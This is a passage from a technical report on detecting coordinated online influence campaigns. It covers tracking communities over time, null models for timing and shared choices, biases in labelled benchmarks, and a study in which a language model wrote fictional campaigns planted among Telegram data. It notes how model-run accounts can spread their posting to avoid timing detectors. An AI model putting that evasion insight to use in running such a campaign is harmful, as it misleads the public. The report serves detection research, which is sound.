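Counting all members equally may be a mistake when most of them stay only briefly. Wang, Wu and Du (2008), in *Community Evolution of Social Network*, divided the histories of six social networks into snapshots and found that about 80% of people appeared in only one or two. Their method therefore follows a community's core members. Each member gains points for every neighbour with fewer connections and loses points for every neighbour with more, and those with a score of zero or more form the core. A later community counts as a successor if it contains at least one core member of the earlier one and at least one of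 its own core members belonged to an ancestor. If the March community's core members were all among the 50 who went to B, this method would follow them there and ignore the 120.

Core members are a sensible way to track a fan club or a research field over time. They are less useful for tracking a campaign whose accounts all behave alike, because Wang and colleagues treat every member as core when all members have the same number of connections. If an operator replaces every account between time windows, any method that tracks members will record the end of one community and the start of an unrelated one.

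Another approach clusters all the windows together, which removes the need to match communities between them. The analyst stacks the graphs as layers, adds an edge between each user and the same user in neighbouring layers, and runs Leiden on the whole stack. Users can still change community between layers, but the extra edges favour continuity, and each community keeps one label throughout. In live monitoring, however, new data can change last week's communities, so the analyst has to rerun the search and may have to revise earlier findings.

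Once the communities are linked, six events can happen to them. All six happen to ordinary readers as well as to campaigns.

| Event | Definition | What could cause it in a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | A community has no predecessor | The operator activates new accounts |
| Growth | A community continues with more members | The operator adds accounts, or real users join in |
| Contraction | A community continues with fewer members | The platform removes some of the accounts |
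| Merge | A community has more than one predecessor | Two sets of accounts start pushing the same story |
| Split | A community has more than one successor | The operator gives the accounts separate tasks |
| Death | A community has no successor | The campaign ends or its accounts fall silent |

The death of a community is the hardest event to date, because silent accounts may come back. Of the methods that He and colleagues discuss, one counts a community as dead if all its members are missing from the next window. Another checks several windows, and two check every window until the data end. Only the methods that check further ahead could recognise a network that an operator leaves inactive between elections.

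A chain of linked communities forms an evolution path. Goldberg and colleagues prove from three simple axioms that a path is only as strong as its weakest link. But a path can end up with different people in it even if every link is good. If a community starts with 200 members, 60% stay at each step, and nobody returns, only about nine of the original members remain after six steps. To claim that a path is one lasting group, the analyst has to compare membership in distant time windows directly.

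### Four years of votes on Balatarin

Bandari and colleagues did this with data from Balatarin, which included more than 1.2 million articles, 26,000 users and 31 million votes from August 2006 to November 2010. Fewer than 3% of the users cast over 55% of the votes. The researchers studied the 352,000 articles about politics and divided them into 110 windows of 30 days, starting two weeks apart. For each window, they connected users by Jaccard similarity and searched for communities with a fast modularity method. The communities had between ten and more than 3,000 members.

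To find out what each community cared about, they looked for articles that received more votes from it than its share of all votes would predict. If a community casts 5% of all votes, an article with 200 votes should get 10 of them from that community. If 40 come from the community instead, the article's score is (40 − 10)²/10 = 90. The highest-scoring articles represent the community, and their wording and the sites that published them show its interests.

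The researchers chose four evolution paths as examples. Paths A and B came before the disputed presidential election of June 2009. The communities in path A focused mostly on international relations, including the nuclear issue, and favoured news organisations outside Iran, such as BBC Persian. Those in path B focused on domestic politics and leaned towards conservative Iranian sites. Paths C and D came later, and their communities supported the Green Movement, the protests that followed the election. Those in path C relied on news agencies, while those in path D preferred blogs and YouTube videos.

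More than half of the users in paths A and B were still in the same path three months later, and between 20% and 40% were there after a year. These figures are better evidence of lasting tastes than the links between neighbouring windows. Neighbouring windows share 16 of their 30 days, so some of the same votes help define the communities in both, while windows three months apart share no votes. The users had no formal tie to one another, and some would have left the site anyway, so the share remaining after a year suggests that their tastes lasted.

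The second test used the articles' sources. The researchers calculated an effective number of sources for each path, which is low when a few sites supply most of its representative articles. They calculated the same number for randomly drawn articles, favoring those with more votes, and divided it by the path's number. For example, the ratio would be 3.6 if the random articles came evenly from 36 sites and the path's articles came evenly from ten. The ratios were 3.60 for path A, 1.74 for B, 2.31 for C and 2.41 for D. This supports the idea that the paths reflect real preferences, although the representative articles were selected because each community liked them unusually well, which would tend to raise the ratios.

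Balatarin changed almost at once after the Iranian government violently suppressed the protests in June 2009. The number of articles nearly doubled, communities grew suddenly, and many paths merged or re-formed around the Green Movement. Conservative and government sources nearly vanished from the major paths and remained only in small communities that came and went. Some users from path B joined other paths, possibly because they had changed their minds. A monitoring system would have reported a burst of community births, merges and deaths, all of which could have happened without fake accounts.

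The researchers only briefly discuss the finding most relevant to this report. In January 2009, one community consisted of 18 users who had all voted identically. Their ten most representative articles all came from fararu.com, which the researchers describe as pro-government. They thought this hinted at a "possibly organized off-site effort" by people who were connected to the site, paid by the same entity, or devoted to a cause. Only some of those explanations involve deception, and the researchers did not investigate which was right.

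Finding the 18 users also took luck. Many researchers ignore very small communities, and the Italian election study focused on communities of more than 20 users. In an unweighted graph, 18 fully connected users share 153 edges, so they could merge with a similar group once the whole graph had about 47,000 edges.

Bandari and colleagues aimed to describe groups of readers with similar opinions, and they had no list of known campaign accounts. They tested the method on 500 simulated users in four opinion groups, and it recovered the groups well when their opinions were distinct. Neither that test nor the real data can show how many campaigns the method would catch or how many innocent communities it would flag.

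### Communities that keep their size and change their members

The Balatarin method finds communities in each window separately, but Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues cluster all the windows together in *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2023, later published in *PNAS*). They collected tweets from the month before the 2019 British election and the month before the 2020 American one, and kept only the 1% of users who retweeted most. In seven-day windows, each starting one day after the last, they connected users who had retweeted the same tweets, using cosine similarity on TF-IDF weights.

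They call any unusual similarity in behaviour "coordinated", even when it is spontaneous, so most of their communities are groups of party supporters and activists. They also include only very active users, so a campaign with thousands of quiet accounts could be absent from the data.

An analyst who tracked only the size of each community would have missed two patterns. Some British communities stayed about the same size while much of their membership turned over. In a community that promoted tactical voting, many users left in each window but tended to come back.

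Much of this also disappears when a month of data goes into one graph. Tardelli and colleagues compared 17 communities from month-long graphs with their weekly counterparts, and 11 matched poorly, with a Jaccard similarity of members below 0.4. The weekly analysis split the single British Labour community into three, which discussed similar subjects but were active at different times.

The users fell into three types, based on how often they changed community and how long they stayed. Stationary users stayed in one community throughout. They made up about half of the users in the British communities but only around 18% in most of the American ones. Volatile users changed community at least three times and never spent as much as a third of the month in one. They made up around 40% of most American communities. The third type changed community and then stayed in the new one for at least a third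 of the month.

Tardelli and colleagues named this third type "influenced", a stronger label than the evidence supports. These users gradually became more similar to their new community before joining it, but they may have started retweeting different accounts because they were persuaded or because they found a better source for the same opinions. Most moves were between communities with similar politics, and some may have appeared only because the algorithm drew an uncertain boundary. *Insights into using temporal coordinated behaviour*, a later paper by Sartori, Tardelli and colleagues, begins to analyse the messages that users saw, which could provide better evidence of influence.

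The study also tested the method on a real campaign, an information operation that the government of Honduras promoted on Twitter in 2019. Twitter later identified the accounts that took part. The test data cover one month and contain about 251,000 tweets from 76,000 users, including both the campaign's accounts and a comparable set of genuine ones. The researchers used three standard scores to measure how well the communities separated the two groups. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, and recall is the share of the campaign's accounts that the method flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals 1 only when both are perfect.

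Following communities through time gave F1 scores from 0.75 to 0.91, depending on the length and spacing of the windows. A single graph for the whole month scored 0.82, so some settings made detection worse. Three-day windows that started two days apart worked best, but the researchers found these settings by trying many combinations on labeled accounts, which an analyst facing a new campaign would not have. The results were also sensitive to the resolution parameter.

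A more serious limitation for everyday use is that the researchers discarded every community with no campaign accounts before calculating the score. The F1 of 0.91 therefore measures how cleanly the campaign separated from its immediate neighbours. It doesn't measure how well the method finds the campaign's community among the innocent ones, which is most of what an analyst would have to do.

### Windows from ten seconds to a day

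Researchers have used windows ranging from a second to several weeks, but have rarely studied window length systematically. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven lengths (10 seconds, 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours and 1 day) on 14 known campaigns. They connected accounts that had reposted the same post within a window, joined each window's graph to the next one's, and used Louvain to find communities. They used the labels identifying campaign accounts only to score the results.

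When communities could be detected in short windows, precision was very high. Few unconnected people repost the same thing within ten seconds of each other, so these communities often consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts. In the Egypt and UAE campaign, the largest community had near-perfect precision in one-minute windows for most of the period. Precision generally fell as the windows lengthened, because the communities then included ordinary users who had reposted the same material.

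However, Panayiotou and colleagues calculated precision only for windows in which campaign accounts formed the majority of at least one community. Most windows met this condition in some campaigns, but almost none did in others. The table shows two campaigns of each kind, with the average number of communities at four window lengths.

| Campaign | How often short windows contained a mostly-campaign community | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour | 1 day |
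|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and UAE | More than 80% of the time | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Ghana and Nigeria | More than 80% of the time | 1.3 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Armenia | Almost never | 1.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 77 |
| Venezuela (first of two) | Almost never | 2.5 | 4.1 | 34 | 196 |

An analyst who used only one-minute windows would have caught the first two campaigns with few false alarms and almost entirely missed the others. Longer windows make slow campaigns visible but increase the number of communities to examine. In one Chinese campaign, the average number of communities rose from 2.9 at ten seconds to 576 at one day. The communities stayed about the same size relative to the campaign's data, so longer windows mostly revealed more groups rather than just merging existing ones.

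When measuring recall, Panayiotou and colleagues count a campaign account as recovered if it appears in any community, even one made up mostly of ordinary users. Longer windows can therefore raise recall simply because more accounts have reposted something that another account also reposted. High recall in this experiment means that most of the campaign's accounts appear in some community, but an analyst would still have to pick them out.

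Overlapping the windows by 50% or 80% hardly changed precision or recall. Tardelli and colleagues had chosen overlapping windows so that two actions on either side of a boundary would still count as close together. The newer result suggests that analysts can often skip the overlap and the extra computing it requires, but Panayiotou and colleagues point out that joining neighbouring graphs may already have solved the boundary problem. They tested only reposts and only Louvain, so likes and votes may behave differently.

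They also found that a community can consist almost entirely of campaign accounts even when its members have few reposts in common. In the Egypt and UAE campaign, accounts that appeared together in one-minute windows rarely shared more than one repost, but repeated matches built up over an hour. An analyst who uses short windows and keeps only strong edges may therefore discard a campaign that would stand out in longer windows.

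An analyst who doesn't know how fast a campaign works has to try several window lengths. Short windows are an easy first check because they produce few communities, most of which deserve attention. But accounts run by language models don't need to repost within the same minute. If an operator spreads the accounts' actions over a day, the analyst has to use long windows, where it is hardest to separate the campaign from ordinary users who share the same tastes.

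## Telling coordination from shared taste

Finding a community doesn't show that its members are coordinating. Louvain and Leiden divide almost any graph into communities, even one in which every account acts independently. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their own method always puts genuine accounts in some community, even when the links between them are weak and due to chance. Yet researchers commonly interpret communities in a co-action graph as coordinated groups, as *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) notes.

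Some innocent accounts, such as those of football supporters, are more alike than chance would explain. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives viral trends, memes and hashtag cascades as examples of people acting alike without a plan. Other innocent groups do have a plan. Mannocci and colleagues count protests, boycotts and online activism as coordination, and stress that researchers have not agreed on a definition. Facebook's first definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, from 2018, also required the group to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing, and a graph of likes cannot show such deception.

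An analyst has to rule out chance, shared taste and open organisation. Statistics can rule out chance and, less reliably, shared taste, but ruling out open organisation takes evidence from outside the graph.

### What a p-value says about two accounts

To test two accounts against a null model, the analyst uses the model to generate many random versions of the data in which accounts act independently, then measures how similar the two accounts are in each. The p-value is the share of random versions in which they are at least as similar as in the real data. If that happens in three versions out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.003, and the kind of independent behaviour the model describes is a poor explanation for their similarity.

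A p-value of 0.003 does not mean there is a 99.7% chance that the accounts are coordinated. A site with 400 users has 79,800 pairs, so about 800 pairs would have a p-value below 0.01 even if nobody coordinated. If 20 pairs were coordinated and the test flagged all of them, they would make up only about 2% of the flagged pairs.

A low p-value can also mean that the null model left out an ordinary reason for accounts to behave alike. If the model ignores that people sleep at night, two strangers in the same time zone will look coordinated.

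### Four definitions of a coincidence in time

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, three of the four researchers behind the layered method) compares four null models for timing. For each item that two accounts both acted on, it averages the same time gaps that the layered method uses. It then makes 100 random versions by redrawing the times of the actions, and counts how many have an average gap no longer than the real one. If r versions do, the p-value is (r + 1)/101, so one shared item can never give a p-value below about 0.01.

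Fisher's method combines evidence from several items by multiplying their p-values and calculating how often independent accounts would produce a product at least that small. Two items with p-values of 0.1 give a combined p-value of 0.056, and five give 0.011. Each pair of accounts gets a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the combined p-value. This score averages zero for independent accounts. The signal strength, μ, is the average score over all pairs of campaign accounts.

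The four models differ in how they redraw the times. Suppose Marta and Nuno each repost the same news story once, four minutes apart. The data cover a year, and both accounts were active during the same 30 days. Both are online only between 8 and 9 in the morning, and everyone who reposted the story did so within the same ten minutes. The table shows the probability of a gap of four minutes or less under each model, assuming all moments within the relevant period are equally likely.

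| Null model | Where the new times come from | Chance of so short a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Anywhere between the first and last action of that type in the data | 1 in 66,000 |
| Uniform-account | Anywhere between the account's own first and last actions | 1 in 5,400 |
| Account-activity | The same date, at an hour when that account is usually active on that day of the week | 13% |
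| Item-virality | The times at which all accounts acted on that item | 64% |

Under the two uniform models, almost any closeness in time counts as synchrony, even when it comes from daily routines or reactions to the same news. The account-activity model treats overlap from daily routines as chance, but two people who respond to a breaking story as soon as it appears will still look coordinated. The item-virality model treats that rush as chance, but it can also miss a campaign that caused the rush, because the campaign's own reposts help define what is normal for the item. None of the four models accounts for both daily routines and viral items.

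The researchers applied the models to 26 known campaigns and to ordinary accounts that had discussed the same subjects. A model that fits ordinary accounts well should give them an average score of zero, and to be useful it should also give campaign accounts a much higher average.

| Null model | Typical score, pairs of ordinary accounts | Average score, pairs of campaign accounts |
|---|---|---|
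| Uniform-modality | 0.055 | 3.43 |
| Uniform-account | 0.021 | 2.57 |
| Account-activity | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| Item-virality | −0.002 | 0.37 |

No model did well at both removing the signal from ordinary accounts and keeping the signal from campaigns. Models that allowed for more ordinary behaviour brought the ordinary accounts closer to zero, but they also removed most of the campaigns' signal. With the item-virality model, the researchers could measure no signal in half of the cases.

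Part of that failure comes from the data, which include only a sample of ordinary accounts, so many posts and links appear with just two users. If each user acted once, the model has only those two times to draw from. The redrawn gap is then either zero or equal to the real one, never longer, so the p-value is always 1. The model would probably work better for a platform that can see everyone who shared the post than for outside researchers.

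All four models also take the choice of items as given. They can show that two accounts reposted the same story suspiciously close together in time, but not that the shared choice of story was suspicious. The analyst therefore also needs to test the choices themselves, especially for campaigns that act slowly.

### Testing whether two accounts chose too many of the same items

The natural baseline for choices is a random graph of users and items that preserves each user's activity and each item's popularity from the real graph but matches users to items at random.

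A small case shows why both conditions matter. A site has 400 users and 100 articles, and every user likes ten articles. Olga and Piet have four in common. If all the articles were equally popular, they would share 10 × 10/100 = 1 article on average, and the chance of sharing exactly X would be

P(X) = C(10, X) × C(90, 10 − X) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which Tumminello and Miccichè (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, used to test whether organisms share more groups of genes than chance would explain. It puts the chance of four or more shared articles at 0.8%.

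But suppose 20 of the articles were on the front page and got 100 likes each, while the other 80 got 25 each. A given user then likes a given front-page article with a probability of 1/4, and any other article with a probability of 1/16. The expected number of shared articles is 20 × (1/4)² + 80 × (1/16)² = 1.56. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derive a general approximation for this correction when the graph is sparse:

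expected overlap = (d₁d₂/N) × (1 + ρ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of items the two users chose, N is the number of items, and ρ is the variance of the items' popularity divided by the square of its mean. In the example, ρ is 900/1,600, or 0.56, which gives the same 1.56. The chance of sharing four or more items rises to 7%.

Now suppose Olga and Piet are both football supporters who like only the 25 football articles. They would share 10 × 10/25 = 4 articles on average even if they chose from those 25 at random.

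| Assumption | Expected shared articles | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 articles are equally popular | 1 | 0.8% |
| Articles are as popular as in the real data | 1.56 | 7% |
| Both users choose only among 25 football articles | 4 | 66% |

Olga and Piet's likes are the same in every row, but their overlap goes from unusual to expected. With 79,800 pairs to test, even a probability of 0.8% would not be convincing. The Bonferroni correction, a standard safeguard, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000006. Even if all articles were equally popular, Olga and Piet would have to share eight of their ten likes to meet that threshold.

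Catalano and Mantegna measured how many false positives come from ignoring popularity in data on organisms and genes, countries and exports, and ingredients and recipes. Their benchmark test used random graphs that kept every node's number of links. In the genetic data, 882 pairs of organisms passed the benchmark test, while 2,067 passed the hypergeometric test, which ignores popularity. For countries, the figures were 672 and 1,532. Recipes contain similar numbers of ingredients, and the hypergeometric test produced no false positives in that data. Votes and likes are usually spread very unevenly, so a social media site probably resembles the genetic and export data more than the recipe data.

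By contrast, a quicker model that keeps activity and popularity correct only on average produced no false positives in any of the three datasets, but it missed between 32% and 57% of the pairs in the benchmark. An analyst worried about accusing innocent people may prefer that error.

### The same similarity can be strong evidence or none

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of baseline to campaigns on Twitter in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*.

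1. List every action as an account and an item, so that an account that used a hashtag five times appears five times with it.
2. Give each account random items from the list, as many as it really used, so that popular items come up more often.
3. Calculate the similarity between two such random accounts, using the cosine of their TF-IDF weights.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels, and count how often the random similarity is at least as high as the real one.

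In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74 in the hashtags they used, so a fixed similarity threshold would have treated them the same. But under the null model, the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the more active pair had one above 0.9. Very active accounts use so many popular hashtags that they look alike. The median similarity of two equally active accounts under the null model rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 at 500.

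Silva and colleagues conclude that the less active pair is probably coordinated, which is a stronger claim than the p-value supports. In a sample of about 800,000 pairs that shared a hashtag, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, roughly the share that chance alone would produce. The evidence has to come from how the small p-values cluster. The researchers therefore multiplied each pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results over all of an account's partners, and ranked accounts by the product. They did not correct for multiple tests, so the product is a ranking score and not a probability.

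The ranking was tested on nine campaigns and scored by the chance that it places a random campaign account above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average score was about 0.75, but scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign and 0.97 for the Cuban one to 0.34 for one of the Iranian ones. In that Iranian case, the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's accounts.

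Shared taste could produce such overlap, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge, because their null model ignores topics and communities. The model assumes that users differ only in how many things they like, so any real difference in taste violates it, and with enough data the test will detect it. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026) uses a similar test to find shared taste in ordinary debate about COVID-19 on Italian Twitter. It looks for pairs of verified users with more retweeters in common than a random graph would give them. A pair that passes has a similar audience, but the result doesn't suggest coordination.

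To allow for taste, an analyst can compare suspected accounts with others that share their interests, as in the football row of the table. But if the campaign's accounts make up most of the comparison group, their own behaviour becomes the norm and the campaign no longer stands out. Item popularity and Newman's weight carry some of the same risk, because a large campaign's own likes make a post look popular. An analyst can reduce the problem by taking the comparison group and the popularity figures from accounts that are not under suspicion.

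### Accounts that change community together

Another possible test is to follow communities over time. If several accounts leave one community and all join the same successor, they may be following the same instructions. The null model is that each member decides independently.

Suppose a community has 200 members in May, and 60 of them are in community C in June, so the transition probability is 30%. An analyst had already suspected ten particular accounts in May, and all ten moved to C. If they moved independently, the chance of this was 0.3 to the power of 10, or about six in a million. Even if only eight of the ten had moved, the result would still be unlikely, since the chance of at least eight moving is about one in 630.

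This calculation is worthless if the analyst picks the ten accounts after seeing where they went. Sixty members moved to C, so an analyst who searches for ten accounts that moved together will always find some, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose them.

Correcting for the search is possible, but it makes the test for significance much stricter. A community of 200 contains about 22 million billion different groups of ten. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a p-value below about two in a billion billion, and six in a million is far above that. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* includes a correction of this kind for an exhaustive search, with a threshold high enough to allow for every possible group of a given size. This is one reason why small groups need a strong signal to be detected.

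The correction for multiple testing is much smaller if the analyst chooses the group beforehand. The group might come from another platform's takedown, accounts registered together, or unusual overlap in May's likes. The analyst can also use June's movement to choose a group and July's to test it, but the time windows should not overlap, or the same likes would count twice. An analyst who lists 1,000 groups in advance can multiply the p-value by 1,000 and still have a convincing result of 0.006.

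Even a group fixed in advance may move together for innocent reasons. The 30% is an average over the whole community. If the ten accounts all follow a columnist who has just changed newspapers, each might have a 90% chance of moving, and all ten would do so about 35% of the time. Large events can also move whole communities at once, as the suppression of the Iranian protests did on Balatarin. The analyst should therefore estimate the probability of moving by looking at unsuspected members with similar tastes and activity in the same time window.

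### What the tests recovered from 26 known campaigns

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä tried their timing models on the same 26 campaigns that Iannucci and colleagues had used to compare 20 earlier methods. The most successful of the new methods, called spectral, gives each account a number that is high if the account has high scores with other accounts whose numbers are also high. It then selects the accounts with the highest numbers.

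The spectral method's best median F1 was 0.62, for reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model. The best of the 20 earlier methods, which looks for synchronised hashtags, had a median of 0.39, and the best earlier method for reposts had 0.34. Across all single types of action, the spectral method's median was 0.40 under the uniform-account model, 0.36 under uniform-modality, 0.24 under account-activity and 0.18 under item-virality. The improvement therefore depends heavily on choosing the right action and null model.

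Both sets of results are also better than an analyst could expect in practice. The researchers gave the spectral method the number of campaign accounts to find. The earlier comparison scored each method on whichever of its communities best matched the campaign, and nobody could identify that community without the labels.

The researchers also used each campaign's size, its signal strength and the number of other accounts to predict how hard it should be to find. Detection is "easy" if a fast test should succeed, "hard" if the signal is too weak for the fast tests they studied but some other test could still work, and "impossible" if no test could be reliable. The table shows the spectral method's median F1, with the number of cases in brackets. Each case covers one campaign's actions, either of one type or of all types combined. These scores count only the campaign accounts that took part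 in that type of action, so they are higher than the figures above.

| Null model | Easy | Hard | Impossible | No measurable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 0.62 (168) | 0.03 (25) | 0.00 (6) | no cases |
| Uniform-account | 0.66 (162) | 0.02 (26) | 0.00 (10) | 0.00 (1) |
| Account-activity | 0.56 (107) | 0.00 (24) | 0.00 (51) | 0.17 (17) |
| Item-virality | 0.35 (72) | 0.04 (13) | 0.00 (14) | 0.23 (100) |

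The prediction worked well in one direction, since the method recovered almost nothing in the hard and impossible cases. But the researchers needed the labels to measure the signal strength. An analyst facing an unknown campaign doesn't have those labels, so they can't use this measurement to tell which category the campaign belongs in.

### Dense groups that are not the campaign

The analyst also cannot tell from the result whether the method has succeeded. The researchers checked each case with a permutation test, shuffling the scores among the pairs of accounts 100 times. A case passed if the real data contained a more tightly connected group than the shuffled data did. Under the uniform-account model, 192 of 199 cases passed, but only 146 produced a group with more campaign accounts than a random selection would contain. All ten of the "impossible" cases passed the test, but the method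 did not find the campaign in any of them.

| Null model | Cases with a significantly dense group | Cases where the group beat a random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 186 of 199 | 133 of 199 |
| Uniform-account | 192 of 199 | 146 of 199 |
| Account-activity | 188 of 199 | 111 of 199 |
| Item-virality | 186 of 199 | 91 of 199 |

The permutation test is probably too easy to pass. Shuffling treats every pair's score as independent of every other pair's, but an account that is always online at busy times will score highly with many others. Groups of friends, supporters and spammers also create structure that shuffling destroys. A significant result shows only that the scores are not randomly scattered, which is true of nearly any real site.

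Combining all seven types of action made this problem worse. The combined data counted as easy for 18 to 23 of the 26 campaigns, depending on the null model. Yet in the groups that the spectral method found, the median share of known campaign accounts was only 4% to 22%. Those groups were also more tightly synchronised than the campaigns, with average scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high, so an analyst who flagged the most coordinated-looking group would usually have flagged the wrong people.

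### How the labels favour campaigns that were easy to catch

All these scores depend on the platform's identification of which accounts belonged to a campaign. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, built the collection from 26 campaigns that the platform had taken down and attributed to 16 state actors. If the platform's investigators missed a campaign, or the more careful accounts within one, those accounts are either missing from the data or counted as ordinary accounts. A method that finds 60% of the labelled accounts may find a much smaller share of all campaign accounts, because the labelled ones are those the platform had already detected.

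Labeling errors can also make a method look worse than it is. Seckin and colleagues chose control accounts, which are labeled as ordinary, from those that had used the same hashtags as the campaign on the same dates. If a campaign account used #crypto, the controls may include a spam network promoting a cryptocurrency. A method that correctly identifies those accounts as coordinated will have lower measured precision, because they count as false positives. Some of the dense groups in the benchmark may therefore be real coordination of another kind, although nobody has established how many.

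The way the researchers collected the controls causes a less obvious problem. The data include each campaign account's entire history, which can run for years, but at most 100 posts from each control account, all from dates on which it matched the campaign. Under the uniform-account model, this difference makes the same behaviour look far more suspicious in a campaign account. If two accounts each have a three-year history, a random action by one has about a one in 13,000 chance of falling within an hour of a random action by the other. If both histories last a single day, the chance is about one in 12.

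The uniform-account model also gave the best results. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä recognise that this points to a flaw in the benchmark. The method may partly be detecting which accounts have a long history in the data, which would not help an analyst on a platform where every account's history is complete. The campaign and control accounts differ greatly in recorded activity. When Silva and colleagues applied activity filters to nine of the campaigns, about half of the campaign accounts had enough posts and shared items to pass, but fewer than 4% of the controls did.

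The controls do not always cover the same conversations as the campaigns. In the median campaign, the controls used 31% of the campaign's hashtags, and in one Iranian campaign they used only 3%. Campaign accounts that used no hashtags have no proper counterparts among the controls. Seckin and colleagues suggest comparing only accounts that were active at the same times, which can reduce some of these differences, but the data will still lack campaigns that nobody caught.

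### How ordinary users removed a finding about thirteen states

Even imperfect controls are much better than none. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined about 120 million tweets from 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to states. It counted how often one state's accounts retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to another's, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states.

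The study had no ordinary accounts for comparison, and it assumed from the start that every interaction between two states' accounts was coordinated, which is most of what it set out to show. The interactions were also rare. Cuban accounts produced the second-highest number, 6,649, only about 0.14% of their 4.8 million tweets. Accounts that tweet constantly about politics will sometimes reply to one another without knowing who runs the other account.

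Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the investigation with the controls from the 26 campaigns. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score for its dealings with another state:

score = (share of the account's retweets or replies that went to that state's accounts) × (that number of retweets or replies ÷ posts by that state's accounts)

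If 20 of an account's 100 retweets were of a campaign's 1,000 posts, the account would score 20/100 × 20/1,000 = 0.004. The score adjusts for how active the account was and how many posts the campaign made. The researchers also compared accounts by the posts, links and hashtags they shared, the similarity of their wording, and how quickly they retweeted the same sources.

For each pair of states, the researchers then used a Mann-Whitney test to check whether the campaign accounts tended to score higher with each other than the matching control accounts did, as they should have if the two states were working together. Twitter had already attributed the accounts to states before the test, so the researchers could not pick whichever accounts happened to match.

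The researchers made 197 comparisons, and the campaign accounts came out higher in only nine. The p-values for those nine ranged from 0.39 to 0.61, far above the usual threshold of 0.05 and the stricter one that 197 tests require. Retweets between the Qatari campaign and the joint campaign of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked suspicious when the researchers added them up, but the p-value was 0.49. According to Wang and colleagues, much of the Egyptian and Emirati activity was aimed at Qatar and Iran, so the two campaigns could have interacted as opponents without collaborating.

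Wang and colleagues presented two partnerships in detail, Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran, and neither is among the nine. But the new study covers only part of the original claim, because it had no controls for six of the thirteen states, including Saudi Arabia, Serbia and Turkey.

The controls may also have set too high a threshold for detecting coordination. The researchers found them through the campaigns' hashtags, some of which were very popular, so controls for different states may have had a lot in common with one another. That similarity could hide real cooperation between a few accounts. Pantè and colleagues accept that the hashtags sometimes led to conversations that were too broad or too narrow. They report finding no evidence of coordination between states, which is a weaker claim than saying there was none.

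## What happens when language models write the campaign

A platform had already caught all 26 campaigns in those tests, and nobody knows how many accounts it missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a campaign themselves and planting it in real data, because they then know every member. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had a language model write the campaigns and planted them among real channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast posts to subscribers and forward posts from other channels. Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on the accounts it removes, so analysts have almost no confirmed campaigns there to test a detector on.

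### Invented campaigns among 195 real channels

The real data consist of 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, mostly in English and Russian, from March to August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concern the war in Gaza or the conflict between Israel and Iran. The researchers inserted campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels into two-week stretches of this data. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one. Every day it published ten ordinary posts about that day's headlines, plus either one or four posts that pushed the campaign's story.

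The stories were fictional. One accused a made-up relief group of diverting aid convoys, and another was a vague rumour that a humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers never posted any of this to Telegram.

They tried 20 configurations and generated each one three times. Depending on the configuration, every channel posted the same text, each channel posted its own paraphrase, half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, or each channel retold the story in its borrowed voice. The channels posted either within five minutes of one another or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Some campaigns ran during a calm fortnight in July, and others during the fortnight in June that began with the Iran–Israel war.

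The researchers then ran five detectors, each with its own definition of a match between two channels.

| Detector | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Identical text | Both channels post the same wording within an hour |
| Shared link | Both post the same web address within an hour |
| Synchrony | Both post in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict |
| Lexical similarity | Two posts within six hours use nearly the same words and word pairs (TF-IDF cosine of at least 0.6) |
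| Semantic similarity | Two posts within six hours mean nearly the same thing (embedding cosine of at least 0.85) |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model used here covers both English and Russian, so it can match a post with its translation.

The detectors that compare posts in pairs turn their matches into a score for each channel. The strength of the tie between two channels is

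w = c / √(n₁n₂)

where c is the number of matches and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts the channels published. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. When the researchers left out the division, large news channels outranked the campaign, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts.

### What each detector found

The table shows results for ten of the configurations. AUC, the measure used to score Silva and colleagues' ranking, is the chance that a random campaign channel ranks above a random real one. The last column gives the share of campaign channels among the top N by semantic similarity, where N is the number of channels in the campaign. Campaigns have ten channels unless the table gives another number.

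| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Synchrony | Lexical | Semantic | Top of the semantic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
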